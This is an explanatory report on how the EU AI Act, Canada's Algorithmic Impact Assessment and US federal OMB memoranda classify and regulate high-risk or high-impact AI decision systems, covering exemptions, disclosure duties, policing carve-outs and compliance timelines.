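Profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour, overrides all four conditions. Scoring a named claimant for fraud is clearly profiling. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling if the system draws no conclusions about them. A customs tool that assesses a shipment from its route, contents and method of payment is not profiling either, because it evaluates the goods.

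A provider can lose the exemption if its system profiles people other than the applicants. The European Commission describes a tool that looks for inconsistencies in a company's hiring decisions, which could meet the third condition for exemption. If the tool also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who interviewed the applicants, it is high-risk. A similar tool that audits anonymised records after the hiring is over stays exempt.

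But profiling alone does not put a system on the Annex III list. A film service profiles its viewers constantly, yet its recommendations are not high-risk because no entry on the list covers them.

### Human reviewers and linked systems

Adding a human reviewer does not change a system's classification, because the system still has the same purpose. The Act also requires human oversight of every high-risk system, so it would make little sense for that oversight to exempt a system from the high-risk tier.

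The work people do can still be evidence that the system's own task is minor. This evidence matters more in the European Commission's examples than the general rule suggests. The tool that summarises medical reports is exempt partly because the case handler must review the relevant information before deciding. Human review does not help exempt a fraud score, because the score already evaluates the claim. The distinction is reasonable in principle, but it assumes that case handlers who have a summary will still consult the reports.

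Providers cannot avoid the high-risk rules by splitting a system into parts that look harmless. The European Commission gives the example of two programs used at a border. The first uses AI to calculate how often people on different routes overstay, without identifying anyone. The second, which isn't AI, uses fixed rules to apply those rates to named travellers and flag some of them for further checks. The two programs together are high-risk, although neither would be on its own. Software that isn't AI can therefore fall under the high-risk rules when it is combined with an AI system.

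The same principle covers AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task in several steps and may pass work to one another. For example, one agent might extract the facts from a benefit claim, a second might compare them with tax records and a third might recommend a decision. The first agent might be exempt if it worked alone, but here it is part of a high-risk system because the agents' combined output influences the decision. A program that only books the claimant's appointment would keep its exemption, as long as it is genuinely separable and nothing it produces affects the assessment.

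### What the main entries cover

The employment entry in Annex III of the EU AI Act covers recruitment and the management of existing workers. Recruitment includes targeted job advertisements, because someone who never sees a vacancy cannot apply for it. One of the European Commission's examples, a tool that grades candidates as "high fit" or "low fit", closely resembles Workday's Candidate Skills Match.

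For people already at work, the entry covers monitoring of performance or behaviour, allocation of tasks according to behaviour or personal traits, and decisions on pay, promotion and dismissal. It protects freelancers and platform workers as well as employees. The Commission includes a ride-hailing app that pays drivers less when passengers rate them poorly, and a tutoring site that suspends tutors whose score stays below 4 out of 5 for three weeks. The Commission excludes software that allocates desks and a tool that comments on a worker's performance only to that worker.

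The benefits entry covers systems that assess whether someone is eligible for essential public benefits or services, and systems that grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Covering reclaims is important because the worst harm in the Dutch childcare scandal came from demands for repayment. The entry also covers systems that decide who gets priority when resources are limited, such as by ranking applicants for social housing.

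Annex III lists five uses in policing:

- assessing someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime
- lie detection
- evaluating the reliability of evidence
- assessing someone's risk of offending or reoffending
- profiling people in the course of an investigation

Face recognition searches like the one that led to Robert Williams's arrest would instead come under the biometrics entry. The European Commission excludes number-plate readers and gunshot detectors from the policing entry because they identify vehicles and sounds, not people. A false alarm from a gunshot detector could still send armed officers towards someone who has done nothing wrong.

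The migration entry covers lie detectors and systems that assess the risk a person poses, help examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits, or detect or identify people. It would cover a project like iBorderCtrl if a border authority put one into service. Britain's visa-streaming tool closely resembles one of the European Commission's examples, a system that uses nationality and similar factors to rank visa applicants by their predicted risk of overstaying.

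The justice entry covers AI that helps judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. A research tool can therefore be high-risk when a judge uses it, but the entry does not cover a law firm's use of the same tool to prepare its arguments. The entry also covers systems intended to influence elections or how people vote.

The European Commission discusses reoffending scores for criminal courts, like those from COMPAS, under policing, although that entry refers to law enforcement authorities and does not mention courts. The Commission treats these scores as high-risk and, because they involve profiling, rules out the exemption.

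### Paired examples from the draft guidelines

The Commission often classifies one tool as high-risk and a similar one as not high-risk. In the table, "not listed" means no relevant entry covers the tool, and "exempt" means an entry covers it but the filter applies.

| High-risk | Not high-risk | What makes the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Gives each traveller a risk score that border guards use to choose whom to check | Forecasts migration flows from aggregate data (not listed) | Whether the output is about an identifiable person |
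| Predicts whether a prisoner will reoffend, to inform a parole decision | Maps where burglaries are likely (not listed) | Whether the prediction is about a person or a place |
| Signals whether an asylum seeker's account is plausible | Transcribes the interview (exempt) | Whether the tool evaluates what the person said |
| Identifies discrepancies that bear on an applicant's credibility | Highlights word-for-word differences between two statements (exempt) | Whether the tool judges what the differences mean |
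| Assesses whether a police informant is credible | Enhances an image for a forensic expert (not listed) | Whether the tool evaluates the evidence or only makes it usable |
| Ranks job applicants for an employer | Ranks vacancies for a job seeker (not listed) | Who controls the tool and sees the results |
| Allocates shifts by punctuality and customer ratings | Allocates work by availability and required permits (not listed) | Whether allocation depends on behaviour or personal traits |
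| Invites people to a health screening after checking their eligibility | Identifies people who need preventive care, without affecting their access to it (not listed) | Whether the tool assesses eligibility |
| Detects people approaching a land border so that a patrol can respond | Detects people in distress at sea, solely for rescue (not listed) | What the authorities will do with the alert |

Most of the migration and policing pairs depend on whether the tool evaluates an identifiable person. This test is fairly easy to apply, but it can miss harm to groups. If software flags everyone on a flight as a health risk and the authorities quarantine them all, the European Commission considers the system outside the migration entry because it has not assessed anyone individually. The system would be high-risk if it flagged only some of the passengers, even though fewer people would then be quarantined.

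The European Commission treats software as high-risk if an employment agency's staff use it to suggest vacancies to job seekers. It sees less need to protect job seekers who use similar software themselves to rank vacancies, because they control the tool and can ignore its advice. But a biased tool could still steer women away from well-paid jobs without any employer being involved.

### The two routes for health care

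Medical devices come under the Act through Annex I, a list of EU product safety laws. An AI system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires an independent body to assess the product. The European Commission gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example. The Article 6(3) filter does not apply to these systems.

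The July 2026 regulation narrowed the definition of a safety component. It excludes AI that serves only convenience, user assistance or better performance, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. In a hospital scanner, for example, software that controls the radiation dose would count as a safety component, but software that rearranges the operator's menus probably would not.

Annex III covers health software that affects access to care or insurance, through three entries:

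- eligibility for public health care, as part of the benefits entry
- risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance
- emergency services, including the classification of emergency calls, the dispatch of ambulances and the triage of patients

These entries leave gaps. For example, a private insurer in Europe might use a tool like nH Predict to decide when to stop paying for nursing home care. That is neither pricing a policy nor obviously assessing an insurance risk, so the insurance entry may not cover it. The benefits entry would probably cover it if the insurer were running a public scheme on the state's behalf.

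The cost-prediction model that Obermeyer's team studied shows a similar gap. It would be high-risk if a public health service used it to decide who gets extra care. If a private hospital used it for its own patients, it might not be high-risk unless it counted as a medical device, even though the bias would be the same and the patients could be equally ill.

### Where high-risk ends and bans begin

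The Act bans some uses of AI, however well the system works. If a system fits both a ban and an entry in Annex III, the ban applies, regardless of testing or oversight.

The line between banned and high-risk uses matters most in crime prediction. The Act bans AI that predicts, based solely on profiling a person or assessing their personality, whether they will commit a crime. A police force could not, for example, score every young man in a city by his address, family and friends to find future burglars. Scoring a convicted burglar before a parole hearing is high-risk but legal under the Act, because the conviction is a verifiable fact that links him to a crime.

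The word "solely" leaves many uses outside the ban, as one of the European Commission's examples shows. When a child goes missing, software looks for possible suspects by analysing people in the neighbourhood who are on the sex offenders' register, including their movements and the kinds of children they have abused before. The Commission considers this high-risk, not banned, because past crimes and other verifiable facts support the assessment. But an old conviction does not connect a person to this disappearance, and if a record of earlier crimes is enough to take the software outside the ban, the ban mainly protects people who have no such record.

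Another example is software that monitors online posts and flags people who may be extremists. The Commission says this is not social scoring, which the Act also bans, because the monitoring is limited to a specific context. It does not explain in that example why the ban on crime prediction does not apply, although it describes the software as predicting people's "likely future behaviour" for the police. The reason may be that holding extreme views is not itself a crime, but a police force would presumably use the flags to find people who might commit one.

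The Act also bans some biometric uses and treats others as high-risk. Software that infers emotions from someone's face or voice is banned in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, and is generally high-risk elsewhere. Police may not use live face recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as searching for a missing person, and the European Commission treats systems used for those purposes as high-risk.

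### Who checks the exemptions

No authority has to approve a provider's decision to use the filter. Before marketing the system, the provider must write an assessment that explains what the system is for, which entry covers it, which condition exempts it and why it does not profile anyone. The provider must also register the system in an EU database. After that, neither the provider nor the organisations that use the system have to meet the requirements for high-risk systems.

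A regulator can ask for the assessment at any time, reclassify the system and order the provider to correct it. If the provider misclassified it to get around the rules, the regulator can also impose a fine. But regulators have to know which systems to examine, and the people affected are unlikely to report a tool they have never heard of. The database is therefore one of the few ways outsiders can learn that an exempt system exists.

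In its proposal for the 2026 changes, the Commission aimed to reduce this registration burden, according to IPEX, a platform where the EU's parliaments share documents. Legislators kept the duty to register, which the EU's final text calls "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". But they deleted two items from the form: a short summary of why the provider considers the system exempt, and a list of member states where it is available.

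The provider still has to name the condition it relies on. A journalist who looks up a welfare tool might learn that its provider claims it does only "preparatory" work, but not the provider's reasons or whether the tool is on sale in her country. Regulators can still obtain the full assessment. The change saves providers little work, since they have to write down their reasons anyway, and it makes a doubtful exemption harder for anyone outside government to spot.

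### Changing the list

The list is exhaustive, so a use that isn't on it is not covered, however much harm it does, until the list is amended. The Commission can amend it through a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation that is quicker to pass than a new law. It can add a use only within one of the eight existing areas, and only if the risk is at least as great as that of the uses already listed, judged by the criteria in Article 7(2). To remove a use, it must find that the use no longer poses a significant risk and that removal would not lower the overall level of protection. The Commission notes that it can also add to or modify the conditions of the filter, which could change the status of many systems without changing the list.

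The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, each have three months to block a change, and either can extend that by another three. They can also revoke the Commission's power. Otherwise the power lasts until August 2029 and then renews for another five years unless one of them objects.

The Commission must consider every year whether the list needs changing. It published a report on that question alongside the draft guidelines, according to Lewis Silkin's *EU AI Act guidance on classifying high-risk AI systems* (2026). The July 2026 regulation postponed the duties attached to the list but did not change its entries.

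The main constraint is that the Commission can add uses only within existing areas. It could probably add another kind of workplace software on its own, because employment is already an area. Companion apps for lonely teenagers do not obviously belong to any of the eight areas, so adding them would probably require an ordinary law passed by both the Parliament and the Council. Lawmakers used that procedure in 2026 to ban AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent.

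## What does the high-risk label require in the EU, and who is exempt?

Under the EU AI Act, the company that supplies a high-risk system must test it, document it and certify that it meets the legal requirements. The organisation that uses the system must supervise it and tell people about it. Police, border and asylum authorities have most of the same duties but can disclose far less, and the Act does not cover AI used exclusively for national security. The duties for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III start on 2 December 2027, but later for many systems already in use.

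Suppose a company develops a tool that scores benefit claimants for possible fraud and sells it to a city's benefits agency in 2028. The tool profiles people, so the Article 6(3) filter cannot exempt it. The company is the provider and the agency is the deployer.

### What the company must do

The company's main duties are in Articles 8 to 20. The law firm Osborne Clarke's compilation, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), reproduces these articles as amended.

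Risk management begins during design and continues for as long as the tool is in use. The company has to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse, such as an official suspending payments as soon as the tool flags a case, without investigating. The company must reduce these risks through better design, safeguards, instructions or training until the remaining risk is "acceptable", a word the Act does not define.

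The company only has to deal with risks it can reduce through the tool's design or the information it supplies. A repayment policy like the one that ruined Dutch parents would be largely outside its analysis, because the authorities set that policy.

The data used to train and test the tool must be relevant, sufficiently representative, and as complete and error-free as possible. The company must also consider what it assumes the data measure. This requirement addresses the flaw in the health model that Obermeyer's team studied. The model used cost as a measure of need.

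The company must look for bias and correct it. To find ethnic bias, it may need data on claimants' ethnicity, but EU data protection law tightly restricts the use of such data. The Act allows a company to use it if other data, including anonymised or synthetic data, would not work, and requires the company to delete it once the bias is corrected. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that amended the Act in July, extended this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, but does not oblige them to test for bias.

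The company has several other duties:

- It must write technical documentation before it sells the tool, keep it up to date and store it for 10 years.
- It must build the tool to record events automatically, so that people can later trace how it worked.
- It must give the agency instructions that cover the tool's purpose, limits and accuracy and, "when appropriate", how well it performs for particular groups.
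- It must design the tool so that staff can interpret a score, override it and stop the system. Staff must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

The tool must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the company must test it against thresholds chosen in advance. The Act gives no figure. The company must also declare the "relevant" measures of accuracy, so a regulator could object to a company that published only a flattering overall percentage. But the Act does not specifically require a false positive rate.

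### Who checks the company's work

For every area in Annex III except biometrics, the provider carries out the conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the requirements, without any outside body. It then signs a declaration, applies the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database. The European Commission can extend outside assessment to the other areas if it finds that self-assessment does not protect people well enough, but it must consider whether there are enough qualified assessors.

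If a regulator later finds that a tool breaks the rules, it can still order the company to correct or withdraw the tool, normally within 15 working days at most. It can also order changes to a tool that meets every requirement but still endangers people's rights.

The company must monitor the tool after selling it and report serious incidents. These include deaths, injuries and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so a fraud score that unlawfully discriminates could count as a serious incident.

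### What the agency must do

Before using the tool, the agency must check that the company has registered it, and may not use it if the company has not. The agency must also register its own use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A junior reviewer who is not allowed to dismiss a flag would not meet that standard.

Once the tool is in use, the agency must follow the instructions, monitor the results and ensure that any data it controls are suitable. Both the agency and the company must keep any logs they control for at least six months. That minimum may be too short for a claimant who appeals a year later, although the Act requires a longer period if one is appropriate to the tool's purpose.

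If the agency has reason to think the tool endangers people's rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend the tool and inform the company and the regulator. An agency that found a bias like the one against women in Sweden's parental benefit model would probably have to do this.

The agency must also tell claimants that it is using the tool on them. The Act does not prescribe the wording, so an agency might explain the tool in a letter or add a line to its application form. Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before introducing a high-risk system at work.

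### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Under Article 27, the agency must assess how the tool could affect people's rights before it first uses it. The assessment has six parts:

1. how the agency will use the tool in its own procedures
2. how long and how often it will use it
3. which groups of people the tool is likely to affect
4. what specific harm those people could suffer
5. how staff will oversee the tool
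6. what the agency will do if the harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints

This assessment can deal with problems outside the company's control. The agency knows whether a flag leads to a phone call or to a search of someone's home, which the company may not know. An honest assessment of the Dutch childcare benefit model would have had to mention the ruinous repayment demands that could follow a flag.

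The agency sends the results to the regulator, using a questionnaire that the EU's AI Office must provide, and publishes a summary in the database. It does not need the regulator's approval. Article 27 does not require the agency to abandon a tool if the assessment reveals serious risks, though other laws might.

The agency can reuse an earlier assessment of a similar case or rely on one written by the company. Since the July amendments, it can also copy relevant parts of its data protection assessment. This avoids duplicate work, but an assessment the company wrote for all its customers might miss how a particular agency uses the flags.

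Article 27's assessment requirement covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. Recital 96 lists education, health care, social services and housing as examples of these public services, so a private hospital might need to do an assessment.

A supermarket in the EU that ranked job applicants with software like Workday's would have to tell them about it but, as an ordinary private employer, would not have to assess its effect on their rights. This exemption is hard to reconcile with the reasons for listing employment as high-risk, which apply to private employers as much as to public ones.

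### What a claimant can ask for

If the agency stops someone's benefits on the basis of the tool's output, Article 86 gives that person a right to a clear and meaningful explanation from the agency of the tool's role and the main elements of the decision. For example, the agency might tell a claimant that the tool flagged a mismatch between her rent and her declared income, that an investigator then found a second bank account, and that the agency stopped her benefit because of the money in it. She could then show that the account belonged to her mother. The article does not mention a right to see the score or the model's code.

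The right applies only when a decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way. This could seriously limit its value to people the tool wrongly flags. If investigators search a claimant's home, find nothing and leave her benefits unchanged, she could argue that the decision to investigate was significant enough, but the agency could reply that it never made a decision against her. Courts will have to settle whether a decision to investigate counts.

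She can complain to the regulator either way, as can anyone who has grounds to think that somebody has broken the Act.

### Lighter treatment for policing and migration

Police and migration authorities must also assess the effect on fundamental rights and assign trained people to oversee their systems. The rules for these authorities differ mainly in what they must disclose and when they can skip a check.

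| | Benefits agency | Police and migration authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Entry in the EU database | Public | Restricted to the Commission and certain national regulators |
| Summary of the rights assessment | In the database | Not in the database |
| Telling people about the system | Under the AI Act | Under the AI Act for migration, but under separate data protection rules for police |
| Reporting serious incidents | No special exception | Police may leave out sensitive operational data |
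| Using a system before its conformity assessment is complete | Only with a regulator's permission | Police may start in an emergency and ask for permission during or after use |

Even the restricted database entries leave out how the system works, what data it uses and its instructions for use. If a provider claims the Article 6(3) exemption for a police tool, the entry also omits which condition the provider relies on, so a regulator would have to ask for the full assessment to find out.

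If a system identifies people at a distance, such as by matching faces on camera against a database, the Act bars anyone from acting on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum. A stadium that was allowed to use such a system would always need two people to confirm a match, but the police might not, even though a false match by the police is more likely to lead to detention.

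Police who search recorded images for a particular suspect or convicted person must request permission within 48 hours from a court, or from an authority whose decisions a court can review. They are exempt when they are identifying a possible suspect for the first time from verifiable facts directly linked to the crime. The search that led Detroit police to Robert Williams would probably fall under this exception, because they had footage of the theft and were trying to identify the thief.

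Another rule might have helped him more, because it bars police from relying solely on such a match to make a decision that harms someone's legal position. But Detroit's police also had a photo line-up, so they could have argued that they had complied.

The broadest exclusion is for systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. None of the Act's requirements or bans covers such uses, whether the user is an intelligence service or a private contractor. A tool that an intelligence service used only to look for spies would be exempt, but if immigration officials also used it to decide asylum claims, that use would be covered.

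### Is scrutiny weakest where power is greatest?

*Automating Authority*, a report by the civil liberties group Statewatch, argues that the Act leaves police and border AI with very little accountability, oversight or transparency. It says secrecy about how authorities investigate crime and control migration "simply increases impunity". It also objects that the Act does not protect people outside the EU, even though some EU systems exist specifically to assess them. A European authority that scores a visa applicant in Nairobi still has duties under the Act, but the applicant may not be able to demand an explanation, because the Act covers affected people only if they are in the EU.

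Statewatch attributes some of the exceptions to lobbying by the police. It obtained a document about the European Clearing Board, an informal group that senior police officers set up. According to the document, the group's work "triggered important changes" in EU governments' positions, including on remote biometrics and on whether police would have to publish which systems they use. A lobby group may exaggerate its influence, but the final law contains exceptions on both subjects.

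Governments' main reply is that some police work depends on secrecy. If a smuggler knew that a border system flagged cars that took an unusually long time to reach the crossing, he could tell his drivers not to stop on the way. The Act therefore protects operational data whose disclosure could jeopardise criminal proceedings. The authorities are still supervised, because regulators with security clearance can inspect the technical documents on their premises.

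Police biometric systems can face a stricter check than the benefits tool, because biometric systems are the only ones in Annex III that may need an outside assessment. They always need one if there are no suitable technical standards or common specifications. A public regulator carries out the assessment when the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities. Several of the Act's bans also apply mainly to the police. The critics are right about public scrutiny, but the Act's technical requirements are not generally weaker for the police.

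The governments' argument still doesn't justify this much secrecy. A smuggler might benefit from a list of the factors a system uses, but would gain little from knowing that the system exists or how often it wrongly flags people. Britain has published false match rates by race and sex for the software its police use to search custody photographs.

Confidential supervision also has a poor record. Sweden's welfare agency kept using its parental benefit model for years after its own supervisory body found fault with it, and withdrew it only after journalists exposed the bias. People outside government would find it much harder to expose a similar problem in a police system missing from the public database.

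Supervision will also be mostly national. The July regulation gave the AI Office sole responsibility for some AI systems but left those provided by police and border authorities to national regulators, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The quality of the checks could therefore vary by country.

### The postponement to December 2027

The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed changes to the Act in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (November 2025). The amending regulation, which came into force on 27 July 2026, delayed the start by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. For systems that are high-risk because of product safety law, such as many medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028.

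The European Parliament and Council said they postponed the rules mainly because the technical standards, the guidance and the national enforcement authorities were not ready on time. They also argued that keeping the original date would have raised companies' costs too much.

Standards matter because the Act is vague. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it meets the corresponding requirement. Without a standard, it has to decide for itself what "sufficiently representative" data means, and a regulator may later disagree. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write the standards in May 2023. The bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended one of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, while the others were still in development.

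This is a good reason to give companies more time, but a weaker reason to delay the duties of the organisations that use the systems. A benefits agency does not need a technical standard to tell claimants that it is scoring them, or to give its reviewers the authority to dismiss a flag. Lawmakers could have started those duties in August 2026 and postponed only the technical ones. Agencies would have had less information from companies, but they would at least have had to tell people about the systems.

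The delay also reduces the pressure to fix systems early. Sweden's welfare agency cited the Act when it withdrew its model, although it was also under investigation. This is only one case, but it suggests an approaching deadline can make an organisation re-examine a system before the rules apply.

Another delay is possible. The new date applies whether or not the standards are ready, so companies could make the same complaint in late 2027 if the remaining standards are still missing.

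The start date of the right to an explanation, in Article 86, is less clear. The postponement covers the rules for classifying systems as high-risk and the duties of providers and deployers, but does not mention Article 86, which took effect with most of the Act on 2 August 2026. However, the classification rules do not apply until December 2027, so a claimant who sought an explanation before then would probably have trouble relying on Article 86.

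### Systems already in use

Many older systems will have even longer to comply, or will never have to.

| System | When the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| Annex III system launched on or after 2 December 2027 | From launch |
| Older Annex III system whose design changes significantly after that date | When the design changes |
| Older system for public authorities, with no significant change | By 2 August 2030 |
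| Older system for private users, with no significant change | Never |
| AI in the EU's large police and migration databases | Exempt until 2030, according to Statewatch |

The exemption depends on when the first copy of a system is launched. If a company lawfully sells one copy of a hiring tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same model for years without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. This gives companies a reason to launch before the deadline and to avoid major improvements afterwards, including ones that might make a tool fairer. Competition will probably force many companies to update their software anyway.

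The postponement widened this gap. Under the original timetable, only systems launched before August 2026 would have qualified, but now those launched in the following 16 months also qualify. A benefits agency that starts using a fraud tool in November 2027 could score claimants with it until August 2030 without having to meet the high-risk duties. Data protection and anti-discrimination law would still apply throughout.

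## How do Canada and the US federal government grade their own AI systems?

Canada's federal departments answer a long questionnaire about each automated decision system, and the score places the system in one of four levels, with more safeguards at the higher levels. The US federal government presumes that AI used for certain purposes is "high-impact" and requires the same set of safeguards for all high-impact AI, but an agency can determine that a particular use is not high-impact. Both schemes bind only public bodies, and in both the organisation that wants to use a system also grades it.

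### Canada's questionnaire

A Canadian department completes the Algorithmic Impact Assessment at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into use, when it must publish the result. The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's official guide, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*.

| Subject | Maximum points | Example of what the questions cover |
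|---|---|---|
| Data | 55 | Whether the system uses personal information |
| Impact | 52 | Effects on rights, health and income, and how reversible they are |
| Project | 22 | Whether the clients include disadvantaged groups |
| System | 17 | What the system can do and who developed it |
| Algorithm | 15 | Whether it can explain its outputs |
| Decision | 8 | What kind of decision it makes or supports |

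Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover what the department is doing about those risks, such as consulting people, keeping an audit trail or protecting privacy. The department deducts 15% from the risk score if it earns at least 80% of these points, and nothing otherwise. The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines the level.

A tool that assesses benefit claims might get 98 risk points, which is 58% of the maximum and would put it in Level III. Strong mitigation cuts the score by 15%, to 83.3 points or 49.3% of the maximum, which would move the tool down to Level II.

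Since 80% of 77 is 61.6, a department with 62 mitigation points gets the whole deduction and one with 61 gets none. The deduction lowers a system's level only if its raw score is not far above a boundary, at roughly 26–29%, 51–58% or 76–88%. A system with a raw score of 65% stays in Level III however good its safeguards are.

### What each level adds

The level determines how much outside review a system needs and whether it may decide without a person. The table shows the main differences between levels in the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's directive.

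| Level | Score | Expert review | Final decision | Staff training | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | None | The system may decide alone | None | None |
| II | 26–50% | At least one expert | The system may decide alone | Documentation | None |
| III | 51–75% | At least one expert | A person | Documentation and courses | Head of the department |
| IV | 76–100% | At least two experts | A person | Documentation and recurring courses, with proof of completion | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

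From Level II upwards, the department must also study how the system could affect different groups, and publish the expert review or a summary of it. At every level, a department must test for bias, monitor results, consult its lawyers and tell people how they can challenge a decision.

The government has since revised the directive. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed keeping the main steps in the table but extending public notices and staff training to Level I. Departments would also have to record complaints and the occasions when staff overrule a system. Anyone refused a benefit with the help of a system at Level II or above would receive an explanation of the main factors behind its output and how officials used it. Departments had until 24 June 2026 to bring systems from before June 2025 into line with the directive,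 according to *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector* in The Button, a consultancy's newsletter.

When the benefits tool in the example drops from Level III to Level II, the department still needs one expert review, but it can let the tool refuse claims without an official, and the head of the department no longer has to approve the tool. A department with good mitigation can therefore be allowed to remove the human decision-maker, who is one of the main safeguards.

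### What the total can hide

Adding up points lets low risk in one area offset high risk in another. An immigration system whose mistakes could do grave and permanent harm might get all 60 points for impact and decision, but only 36 of the other 109 points if it uses simple, well-organised data. Its total would be 96, or 57%, and strong mitigation would reduce that to 48%, which is Level II. The directive's description of the levels usually places decisions with irreversible effects in Level IV.

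A real system with such serious effects would probably score more points elsewhere, such as for using sensitive personal information. But the formula does not guarantee it a high level, because no rule assigns one for a severe enough impact alone. The EU's "severity-first" approach has the opposite weakness, because good testing cannot move a system to a lower tier.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer to a question. This is cautious for the mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm. For the risk questions, the rule is flawed, because a department that does not know whether its system could harm people with disabilities may score lower than one that knows it could.

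Some mitigation points also reward departments for things they already have to do. For example, the questionnaire covers the process for challenging a decision, although the directive requires departments to tell people about their options at every level. The Secretariat can correct such faults by changing the questions or weights, and it has revised the scoring several times since 2019 (Kaye, 2024, *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*).

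### Which Canadian systems escape

A Canadian department must complete the questionnaire even when an official makes the final decision, because the directive also covers partly automated decisions. The Government of Canada's scope guide also includes pilots whose results contribute to decisions about real clients.

The directive leaves out some systems, mostly because of who uses them or when they were built. It does not cover the Canada Revenue Agency, the tax authority, because of the law that created the agency. This is a large gap, given that the Dutch childcare scandal happened at a tax authority. The directive also leaves out the armed forces, national security systems, and systems from before April 2020 that departments have not significantly modified. For national security systems, the government asks departments to follow as many of the rules as they safely can. A department that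 cannot meet a requirement can ask a government-wide review board for an exception.

Canada also published its first public register of federal AI uses in November 2025 (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). The US already had a similar inventory.

### From two American categories to one

Under the Biden administration, the Office of Management and Budget's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as M-24-10, required minimum safeguards for "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI and listed uses that it presumed to be one or the other. The Trump administration replaced it in April 2025 with M-25-21, which merged the two categories into "high-impact AI".

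The new memorandum kept much of the earlier structure. Agencies still have a Chief AI Officer, publish an inventory of their AI uses every year and apply minimum safeguards to the riskier ones. But the memorandum also directs agencies to remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements". It dropped the Chief AI Officer's duty to promote equity, although agencies' impact assessments must still address unlawful discrimination.

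Under M-25-21, AI is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with legal, material, binding or significant effects. The effects may be on people's rights, safety or access to things such as housing, credit, jobs and government services, or on critical infrastructure and strategic assets.

OMB, the White House budget office, did not define "principal basis". The wording "a principal basis" suggests that a decision can have more than one, so an agency should not be able to avoid the high-impact label just because an official also considered other evidence. The memorandum also says AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight. But a tool can be part of a high-impact process without being high-impact itself, if its output is not a principal basis for the decision.

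It can be hard to tell whether a fraud score is a principal basis for a decision. If an official opens an investigation into every claimant who scores above 0.8, the score is plainly a principal basis for those investigations. If the official reads the whole file and sees the score on the last page, the answer depends on how much the score influenced her, which she may not know. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policy, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process. Canada's test is close to that question.

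### The presumed uses

The memorandum lists 15 categories of presumed high-impact use. Several cover physical dangers, such as robots, hazardous chemicals and the safety of infrastructure. The ones closest to the EU's list are:

- policing, including risk assessments, identifying suspects and biometric identification
- immigration, asylum and travel, including assessing the risk that foreign nationals pose
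- federal benefits and services, including eligibility, fraud detection and penalties
- health care, including diagnosis, treatment and the allocation of care under public insurance
- federal employment, including screening applicants, pay, promotion and dismissal

This list includes several uses that the EU's strict tier largely leaves out: forecasting crime, tracking private vehicles over time in public places, and translation that directly informs an agency's decision.

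The drafting weakens the list, however. According to OMB, the presumption applies to AI in these categories "that serves as a principal basis" for a decision, but an agency rebuts it by showing that the AI isn't a principal basis. Read literally, the presumption therefore depends on the point that agencies are most likely to dispute. The memorandum's procedural part is clearer, because it requires written documentation whenever an official decides that a use in one of the 15 categories isn't high-impact.

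### What high-impact status requires

An agency with a high-impact system must follow seven minimum practices:

1. test the system before deployment, in a way that reflects expected real-world results
2. complete an impact assessment
3. monitor the system for poor performance and harm
4. train the people who operate it
5. provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
6. give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate"
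7. let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate

The impact assessment must compare the system's expected benefits with the existing process, which addresses the objection that officials make mistakes too. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk, which makes it harder to blame the software later.

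The sixth practice could give people more than the EU AI Act, which gives them a right to an explanation but not to a second decision by a human. But the memorandum states that it does not create rights for the public, so someone who is refused an appeal cannot enforce the memorandum as they could a statute. An agency that fails to meet the minimum practices is supposed to stop using the AI, and the agency and OMB are responsible for making sure that it does.

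### Three ways out

Agencies can avoid some or all of the minimum practices in three ways.

| Way out | Who decides | Main condition | Public justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding that a presumed use is not high-impact | An agency official, who notifies the Chief AI Officer in writing | The use does not meet the definition | Required |
| Waiver | The Chief AI Officer, who cannot delegate the decision | Compliance would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations | Required |
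| Pilot | The Chief AI Officer | Limited scale and duration, with a choice to take part where possible | Not required |

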